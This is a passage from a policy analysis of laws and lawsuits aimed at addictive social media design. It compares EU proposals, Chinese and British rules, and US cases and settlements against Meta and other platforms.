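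Article 17 covers addictive design, which it defines mainly as features that encourage "compulsive" or "excessive" use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* ("The EU moves to contain algorithmic addiction"; 张, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds notifications unrelated to the user's own activity and describes the AI features as ones that simulate a relationship to keep people talking.

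Companies could keep all of these features for adults, and their main obligation would be to provide a way to turn them off. The Act is stricter about deception. It would ban ten dark patterns outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and prohibit any interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.

Several further bans would protect only minors. The Next Web reports that companies could not offer them loot boxes. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that companies could not knowingly target minors with advertisements based on profiling, and that games would have to disable virtual currencies for them until a parent approved. These bans concern spending and advertising more than scrolling. For limits on minors' feeds, the Commission relies largely on the KIDS Act.

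The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The rules would apply twelve months after the Act enters into force, which according to the blog is a short time for every consumer business in the EU to redesign its interfaces.

### Applying the definitions to a video feed

Suppose Nadia lives in Lisbon and both proposals have become law as drafted. She opens a short-video app that plays clips automatically, chooses most of them from strangers' accounts, and rewards people for opening it every day. The table shows how the two laws would probably apply to the app's main features.

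| Feature | Would it bring the KIDS Act's age limits into play? | What would the Digital Fairness Act give adults? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | Probably, as encouragement to heavy use | An off switch |
| Endless page | Probably, for the same reason | An off switch |
| Ranking based on the user's profile | Yes | No off switch in the examples reported so far |
| Videos from accounts the user doesn't follow | Yes | No off switch in the examples reported so far |
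| Alert about a popular video | Probably | An off switch |
| Alert that a friend has replied | Probably not | Probably nothing, because it concerns the user's own activity |
| Reward for opening the app every day | Probably | An off switch |

Nadia could therefore turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and the daily reward, and still be notified when her friend replied. But the system would keep recommending house renovation videos, because she rarely skips them, unless she also found the separate setting that the DSA requires. Her 14-year-old cousin could have an account only if a parent set it up, and could use it for only an hour a day.

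The KIDS Act has a more predictable test than the Digital Fairness Act, but it covers more harmless services. For example, it would classify a small site of gardening videos as a risky service just for using profiling to recommend tutorials, even if nobody used the site compulsively. The Digital Fairness Act would cover the site only if its features encouraged compulsive or excessive use, which seems unlikely.

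### What counts as excessive?

Critics object that nobody can tell what counts as addictive design. The DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* notes that the term still lacks a precise definition and that people often treat it as a kind of dark pattern. ITIF rejects the category altogether.

"Excessive" could refer to a number of hours, to harm such as lost sleep, or to use beyond what the person wanted, and each definition covers different people. A retired man who happily watches train videos for five hours a day has no self-control problem, unlike a student who means to watch for ten minutes before an exam and stays for forty. "Compulsive" sounds more medical, and a company could argue that it covers only the small group of users with symptoms of addiction.

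It is also unclear how many people a feature has to affect. If autoplay adds two minutes a day for most users and two hours for one user in a hundred, the average increase is only about three minutes. A regulator who looked at averages might clear a feature that one who looked at the worst-affected users would reject.

The vagueness is less harmful in the Digital Fairness Act than it would be in a ban. If a regulator wrongly classified a feature as addictive, the company would have to add a switch, and people who liked the feature could keep it on. The KIDS Act is riskier, because a broad reading of "heavy use" could deny a 12-year-old access to a useful service.

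The Digital Fairness Act also leaves unclear how its parts fit together. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature covered by Article 17 might also be illegal under the ban on manipulative interfaces, even if users can turn it off. If so, companies would need to know which features they have to remove and which only need an off switch. If not, a company could answer a charge of manipulation by pointing to the switch.

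### Putting a price on lost time

张 reports the Commission's estimate that the Digital Fairness Act would save consumers €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035. When the Commission also counts the time people lose to unfair practices, it puts the benefit at €13.7 billion a year. Companies would spend about €678 million a year on compliance.

The €88.4 billion comes to about €8 billion a year if spread evenly over eleven years. Lost time therefore seems to account for the remaining €5.7 billion or so, or about €13 a year for each of the EU's 450 million inhabitants. If an hour is worth €10, the Commission expects the law to save the average person only about 75 minutes a year. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems added 48 minutes a day to their participants' phone use.

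The estimated harm depends heavily on how an hour is valued. Someone who spends an hour trying to cancel a subscription gets nothing from it, so valuing that hour at roughly a wage is reasonable, but an hour of scrolling that a person half regrets was usually half enjoyable too. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about 22 cents a day, or less than 30 cents for each hour of overuse. Valuing the same hours at €10 would make the estimated harm more than thirty times as large.

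The Act as a whole would pass a cost-benefit test even if lost time counted for nothing, since the €8 billion in savings is nearly twelve times the cost of compliance. But most of those savings presumably come from the rules on subscriptions, prices and hidden charges. The rules on feeds save people little money, so the economic case for them depends almost entirely on the value of time. The compliance figure includes what companies would spend to follow the rules but not the advertising revenue they would lose if people watched less.

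### Who has to turn it off?

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that it rejected the idea partly out of concern about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. She objects that the law leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design and test. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. That figure excludes respondents who opposed EU action, so it is a poor guide to what Europeans in general would choose.

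Journalists at the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org have similar doubts. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* ("How the EU wants to protect consumers online"), warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (roughly, "Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a slacker of a law"), complains that the act is too gentle on addictive mechanisms.

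Cookie banners are a discouraging precedent. Privacy law gave people a choice about tracking, but many websites made refusing so tedious that users blamed the law. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that companies will do the same with off switches, and that politicians will then use the public's irritation as a reason to weaken the rules. Article 29 of the draft would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, so a company that hid the switch deep in its menus would risk a fine. But that would not help people who never look for a switch, as the low take-up of existing tools for customising feeds suggests.

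The Commission's own case against TikTok supports the critics. In February it complained that TikTok's tools put too much work on users and their parents, yet in November it proposed a law that relies on users to act. Someone who turns off autoplay has to decide only once, whereas a screen-time reminder requires a new decision every night. For people who already want to cut down, a permanent switch might therefore work better than the tools the Commission criticised, but it wouldn't help complacent users.

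A default of "off" would reach them too. The Commission treats disruption to business models as a reason against it. But if requiring people to opt in would cost companies a lot of revenue, many users presumably don't value these features enough to turn them on.

A Dutch MP wants to go further and ban harmful addictive design features on all digital platforms (Euronews, *Dutch MP proposes ban on digital's 'harmful addictive design features'*, 2026). A national ban might not last long, since both EU proposals are regulations, which apply directly in every member state and leave little room for different national rules.

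### China and Britain

China has regulated recommender systems since March 2022, when the Cyberspace Administration of China's provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect. They ban algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require companies to let people turn off personalised recommendations. On paper, China therefore bans for everyone the addictive design that the Digital Fairness Act would mostly let adults switch off. But the provisions do not define addiction, so officials have wide discretion over how to apply them.

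China's rules for children are stricter and more specific. Since 2021, minors have been allowed to play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. That year Douyin also limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocked them from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Since January 2024, national regulations have required video, livestreaming and social media services to provide a mode for minors that lets parents manage their children's time. China can enforce such limits more easily than the EU because online accounts there are tied to people's real identities, although a child can still get around them by borrowing a grandparent's phone.

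Britain, which is outside the EU, is focusing on age. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms that children use to assess the risks to them, including from features such as autoplay that affect how much they use a service. The government now plans to keep under-16s off social media, as Australia has tried to do since December 2025. The plan was still before Parliament in November 2026, but 张 reports that it could become law by the end of the year and take effect in spring 2027. British teenagers would then have to wait a year longer than French or German teenagers would under the KIDS Act. At 16 they would get autoplay and infinite scroll, with no new right to switch them off.

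## What have American courts and legislatures decided?

In the United States, most of the change to feeds so far has come from lawsuits, while the European Union is trying to change them through new laws. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta on consecutive days. In August, the company agreed with 47 states to limit how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. State legislatures have also passed laws on feeds, but technology companies have challenged several of them as restrictions on free speech, and judges have blocked some.

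### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 19-year-old woman, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this harmed her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled with her. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, went to trial, where a lawyer accused them of building "digital casinos".

*YouTube, Snap and TikTok settle school district's social media addiction claims* (Novak Jones and Raymond, 2026) reports that on 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent for designing platforms that harm young people. The jury awarded $6 million in total. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff generally has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial cause of the harm. The jurors therefore didn't have to decide whether a feed works like a slot machine, or whether social media addiction is a medical condition. They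 also had to consider only one person's life, so their verdict is not evidence of how many other people the platforms have harmed.

Six million dollars is trivial for Meta and Google, but the case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. If a thousand plaintiffs each won the same amount, the companies would owe $6 billion. In May, YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled a school district's claims.

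The trial judge refused Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and Google has said it will appeal too. The appeal matters more for later cases than the jury's verdict, which sets no precedent, because a published ruling by California's Court of Appeal on the legal theory would bind trial courts across the state.

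### Suing over the design instead of the posts

American platforms have a defence that casinos and cigarette companies lack. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court can't treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta.

Under the test courts commonly use, the immunity defeats a claim if the defendant provides an online service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else supplied the information. Lawyers for young users concentrate on the second condition. They argue that Meta and Google have a duty to design a reasonably safe product, as a carmaker does, and that this duty has nothing to do with publishing. On this theory, a girl who starved herself after watching a video about extreme dieting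 couldn't sue YouTube for hosting the video, but she might be able to sue over an autoplay feature that kept her watching until three in the morning.

The Los Angeles judge accepted the theory and held that the claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues", as Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) recounts. A judge in New Mexico reached a similar conclusion in a separate case against Meta. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) acknowledges that no binding authority settled the question there and relies on three decisions from elsewhere:

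- In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving. Snap had built the filter itself, along with a system of rewards that encouraged dangerous behaviour.
- In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), another federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl after TikTok's algorithm showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video. It held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover it.
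- In a 2025 case against TikTok, the Nevada Supreme Court held that the state could sue over features designed to keep children on the app, because the claim concerned the safety of the app and not a failure to remove posts.

The courts denied immunity in these cases for different reasons. In the Snapchat and Nevada cases, they separated a product's design from other people's speech. In Anderson, the court treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. But TikTok can then argue that the Constitution protects that speech, so a plaintiff who relies on Anderson to get past Section 230 may face a harder case at the next stage.

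Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks a platform's design can't be separated from its content. He imagines an Instagram with the same endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations, on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would get hooked or sue, so in his view the harm must come from the content. The law professor Eric Goldman also calls the line between design and content "illusory", because a social media service consists of third-party content and its design determines how that content appears.

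The thought experiment shows that design can't hold people's attention without content, but the harm could still require both design and content. A missing handrail is a defect even though nobody is injured until someone uses the stairs. Researchers can test what a feature contributes by changing only that feature and keeping the videos the same. The randomised experiment on autoplay did roughly this, and people watched less when autoplay was off.

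This answer works well for autoplay, endless pages and notifications, but much less well for ranking, the part of a feed that critics most want to change. Changing the ranking changes which posts people see, so nobody can change the design while holding the content constant.

### What Meta's own documents said

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, and the court divided the case into two trials. The first ended on 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict. A jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, which covers misleading statements and omissions about a product. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Each violation stood for a person under 18 who had used the platform without proper information about its risks. For comparison, Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users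 aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024.

Outsiders rarely see what platforms know about their users. The New Mexico case made some of Meta's internal research public.

| Date | Internal source | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A report that several witnesses discussed | A description of autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Research on inappropriate contact with children | A finding that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers |
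| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals", a presentation drawing on nearly 80 of Meta's own studies | A warning that teenagers' pursuit of novelty and reward makes them very vulnerable, and a diagram linking fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent |
| August 2022 | "Late Night Use", a presentation | Estimates that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours likely to displace sleep |
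| June 2023 | "Youth Well-being", a presentation | A finding that younger users felt the most interference with their lives, and a note that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms" |

The documents are much better evidence of what Meta knew than of how much harm it caused. "Problematic use" depends on where the threshold is set, and the 18.3 per cent could include many teenagers with mild problems. But Meta's researchers had identified a vulnerable group, the features that affected it and the link between notifications and time spent, so the company can't easily argue that it had no reason to look for safer designs. The 2023 note also supports the claim that feeds maximise engagement, and suggests that engagement counted for more in teenagers' feeds than in adults'.

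A court also has to consider whether Meta had alternatives. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that the company could ask users more often what they value, rely less on their impulsive reactions, and measure value over the long run. He had found that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments instead. The changes he described are essentially the remedies that follow from the research on self-control, and none would require Meta to remove any posts.

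### A factory that pollutes

The second New Mexico trial, held in May without a jury, was about whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. The usual examples are smoke and polluted rivers. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory to limit what the judge could order, arguing that a court may tell a factory to stop polluting but not to close. The judge agreed and then used the comparison against Meta, describing the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as pollution that had spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

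The judge found that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. Much of the statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, a health science expert called by the state. He estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Among those with any concern, the share was 21 per cent. Together, these figures imply that nearly half of the age group had some concern, so the category must be broad.

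Estimates like these assume that social media use causes the difference in depression between heavy users and others. Suppose half of 1,000 teenagers are heavy users, and 150 of them have symptoms of depression, compared with 100 of the others. If heavy use causes the whole gap, then 50 of the 250 cases, or 20 per cent, would not exist without it. But if depression leads teenagers to go online more, the survey would produce the same 20 per cent even if social media had caused none of the cases. Ward adjusted for other factors recorded in a 2023 survey and consulted studies with stronger designs, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether the heavy use or the depression came first.

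Meta's experts testified that studies had not definitively established that social media causes mental health problems. The judge thought they had set too strict a test and ignored too much of the other evidence, including testimony from doctors and teachers. A court can't wait for a perfect experiment, so weighing all the evidence together is reasonable. But the ruling doesn't resolve the scientific dispute, and a different judge could have found Meta's experts more convincing.

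Meta also pointed out that it was not the only possible cause. More American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram, and young people in New Mexico face poverty, violence and a shortage of mental health care. The judge replied that a company can be responsible for a nuisance without being its only cause. He also noted that school staff had described Instagram as their biggest problem, and he linked this to its emphasis on personal relationships. That testimony was largely about bullying, threats and distraction, and much of the rest of the case concerned adults who prey on children. The ruling therefore does not clearly show whether engagement optimisation by itself harms people.

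On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's penalty. Most of the fund, $420 million, is for treatment. The judge shortened the state's proposed 15-year programme because a court can order a company to repair existing harm but not harm that may arise years later. He also required warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. That limit is about three hours a day, which would not change most teenagers' habits. Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and has said it will appeal.

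### The settlement with 47 states

A much larger case opened on 18 August 2026 in federal court in Oakland, California. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, reports that the four states that went to trial first sought roughly $200 billion in penalties and changes to the platforms. The states accused Meta of deceiving the public about risks, using features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

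Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that internal studies had found far more harmful experiences among young users than the company publicly admitted. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that prompted teenagers to close the app. They accused him of publicly promoting it even though very few teenagers used it, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026).

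Meta settled on 26 August, less than two weeks into the trial. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a court judgment the day she received it, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. Part of the agreement depends on what Meta's main rivals do.

| Term | Meta alone | If the main rivals accept similar terms |
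|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | One hour on each platform |
| Overnight block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payment over ten years | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the overnight block. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers, stop notifications at night and during school hours, and let teenagers choose a feed that isn't personalised, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) also describes compulsory pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of use. These apply by default, so they should reach far more teenagers than "Take a Break"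 did.

The settlement changes how long teenagers can use a feed much more than how the feed works. Meta can keep ranking posts by predicted engagement for every teenager who doesn't choose the other feed, and nothing changes for adults. If the rivals join, the one-hour limit will apply to each platform separately, as in the KIDS Act, so a teenager who uses several could still spend more than two hours a day on feeds.

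An independent auditor will have access to company data and staff, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will see summaries of the findings. The audit could be one of the most useful parts of the agreement, because Kleinberg and colleagues proposed breaks as a test of moreishness, and Meta will now interrupt millions of teenagers at fixed times. The public will learn how many close the app at each pause only if the auditor asks for the figures and publishes them.

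OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that critics of the industry call its recent defeats a "Big Tobacco moment", after the 1990s lawsuits that changed how cigarette companies advertised. But Meta's rivals have not agreed to anything, and Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the extra payments would ever fall due. The privacy group EPIC points out that roughly 30 per cent of the money is not guaranteed. Meta also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to adopt its terms, because otherwise teenagers who reach its limit can open TikTok. Some critics therefore see the deal as a way for Meta to write rules for its competitors.

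The settlement doesn't include New Mexico, Texas or Florida, and it doesn't set a legal standard of care outside the places that joined. Individuals and school districts can still sue, and hundreds of their claims against Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok are before the same judge.

### State laws on feeds

Legislators have tried three approaches: restricting personalised feeds for minors, limiting minors' time and requiring warnings.

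New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 takes the first approach. It defines an addictive feed as one that recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based on information associated with the user or their device. A company may not show such a feed to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. The definition excludes search results, private messages and posts from accounts the user has asked to follow, so a teenager could still have a chronological feed. California passed a law with an almost identical definition the same year.

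| Law | Main rule | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | No addictive feeds or related overnight notifications for under-18s without a parent's consent | Takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules, which were still in draft in September 2025 |
| California, Senate Bill 976 | No addictive feeds for minors without a parent's consent | A federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025 but blocked its rule on like counts; the statute requires age checks from January 2027 |
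| Virginia, 2025 law | One hour a day on each platform for under-16s unless a parent allows more | A federal judge temporarily blocked it in February 2026 |
| Minnesota, California and New York, warning-label laws | Mental health warnings on social media | Minnesota set a start date of July 2026 and California of January 2027; New York's governor signed its law in December 2025 |

Companies can comply with the New York and California laws without losing their young users. Virginia's rule is simpler, but it cuts off a teenager watching chemistry lessons as well as one scrolling through strangers' videos. *Meta, YouTube, TikTok And Others Bag A Win* (Gairola, 2026), a news article on the Virginia case, reports that the judge found the law probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

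Six months later Virginia joined the settlement with Meta and obtained a two-hour limit on Facebook and Instagram. A company can agree to restrictions that a legislature might not be able to impose. Calvert cites the criticism, one of several of the settlement, that states can use the threat of enormous penalties to get around constitutional limits. A supporter could answer that Meta had good lawyers and chose to sign.

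Warning labels also raise a constitutional problem because they force companies to say something. Governments have more freedom to require factual and uncontroversial statements, such as the number of calories in a burger. Whether feeds harm the average teenager is still in dispute, so companies can object to a label that treats the question as settled. A label that told teenagers how long they had been scrolling would be much easier to defend.

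### Is a feed a form of speech?

The survival of most of these laws will depend on how courts apply the First Amendment to feeds. The industry starts with a strong argument, because the government can't tell a newspaper editor which stories to put on the front page. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that platforms exercise a similar protected judgement when they select and arrange other people's posts according to their own standards. But the majority expressly declined to decide whether that protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave.

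An engagement-ranked feed is close to that case but doesn't quite fit it, because the predictions come from users' behaviour while a company decides that a reply counts for more than a like, or that posts from strangers should rank lower. Companies' two defences are also hard to combine. Presenting the ranking as an expression of their own views strengthens their First Amendment claim but brings them closer to the reasoning in Anderson, under which they lose their immunity for recommendations. The First Amendment claim becomes weaker if they describe the ranking as a neutral tool that gives people what they want.

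In a Hoover Institution podcast, three law professors discuss how far governments can regulate. Matthew Lawrence, who came to the subject from research on drug addiction, says a court should take each feature separately and first ask whether it expresses anything. If it does, the court should then ask whether the rule depends on content. Rules that do are very hard to defend. For the others, the state must show that it has a sufficient interest and that the rule fits it closely.

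The federal appeals court that ruled on California's law blocked its restriction on showing minors the number of likes, because like counts convey information and the restriction therefore depended on content. The restriction on personalised feeds was easier to defend, at least at that stage, because the challengers had not shown that all such feeds are expressive. The court left open whether particular feeds are protected, so individual companies can still argue that theirs are.

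Lawrence thinks some design choices express nothing. Suppose an app collects five likes for a teenager's photograph and holds them until she is most likely to come back. She sees the likes but not the decision about timing, so it is hard to say what message a ban on the delay would suppress. A rule against spacing out good posts to create unpredictable rewards might be defensible for the same reason. But it would have little effect if companies don't do this deliberately, and nobody has shown that they do.

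Eugene Volokh, Jane Bambauer and Lawrence agree that the First Amendment allows governments to regulate gambling, but they disagree about why. Volokh and Bambauer emphasise the exchange of money. Bambauer thinks a law against gambling for fake currency, just for fun, would be different, and a free feed is more like that than like a slot machine. Lawrence would also consider what makes gambling dangerous, and might extend the exception to other products that cause the same kind of compulsion. The casino comparison could therefore have legal consequences, but only if judges define gambling by its effects on people rather than by the exchange of money.

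Volokh mainly objects that people have a right to be persuaded, even by methods that others consider manipulative. Religions encourage daily habits, ask for money and can be painful to leave, and some people think they prey on the vulnerable. Yet a court would hardly let the government require a warning that tithing may be habit-forming. Bambauer adds that news organisations have long known that frightening stories bring people back, and that politicians test which messages inspire the most devotion. If "addictive" just means that people like something so much that they keep returning to it, a government could use the word against any effective speaker.

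Lawrence replies by citing a Supreme Court case about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus that some Native Americans use in religious ceremonies. The court held in 1990 that Oregon could apply its general ban on the drug to this religious use. He argues that a state could likewise ban a particular technique for inducing compulsion and apply the ban everywhere, including in churches. The comparison is more persuasive for a technique that has little to do with ideas, such as autoplay, than for the choice of posts, because taking a drug is conduct, whereas selecting what people read is an editor's work.

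So far, judges have been more willing to let people sue over design than to let legislatures limit access. One possible reason is that a time limit blocks everything on a platform, including news and political debate, while removing autoplay leaves every video available. This could change quickly, because Meta is appealing in both California and New Mexico and the Supreme Court has not settled whether engagement ranking is speech.

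### What happens to smaller services?

Masnick calls Meta a terrible company and has no sympathy for it, but he worries about everyone else. Every website that carries other people's posts has to put them in some order, and even "newest first" is a design choice. If a plaintiff can avoid Section 230 by describing such a choice as a defect, he argues, the immunity will remain law but protect nobody, and only a few giant companies will be able to afford to host what people write.

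He mainly fears the cost of defending a case. Under Section 230, a judge can dismiss many lawsuits at the start, but a claim about negligent design can require months of document requests, expert witnesses and a trial. For example, a parent might sue a volunteer who runs a forum for people with eating disorders, claiming that its email alerts made a daughter's illness worse. Even with an excellent defence, the volunteer might have to close the forum because a lawyer would cost $200,000.

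The forum would be much less likely than Meta to lose at trial. Negligence depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances, and a volunteer has no team of researchers, no experiments on millions of teenagers and no income that rises with each extra minute of use. But lawyers could still use the threat of a trial to get a settlement. A statute could prevent this by applying only to services above a certain size, as the EU's strictest rules do, whereas a jury can decide only the case in front of it.

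The verdicts may also discourage research inside large companies. Much of the most damaging evidence against Meta came from its own staff, who had studied late-night use and recognised which features were "addictive-like". A rival's lawyers might now advise it against such research. American law has no general equivalent of the EU's duty to look for serious risks, so a company could avoid studying its teenage users and have fewer incriminating documents to hand over.
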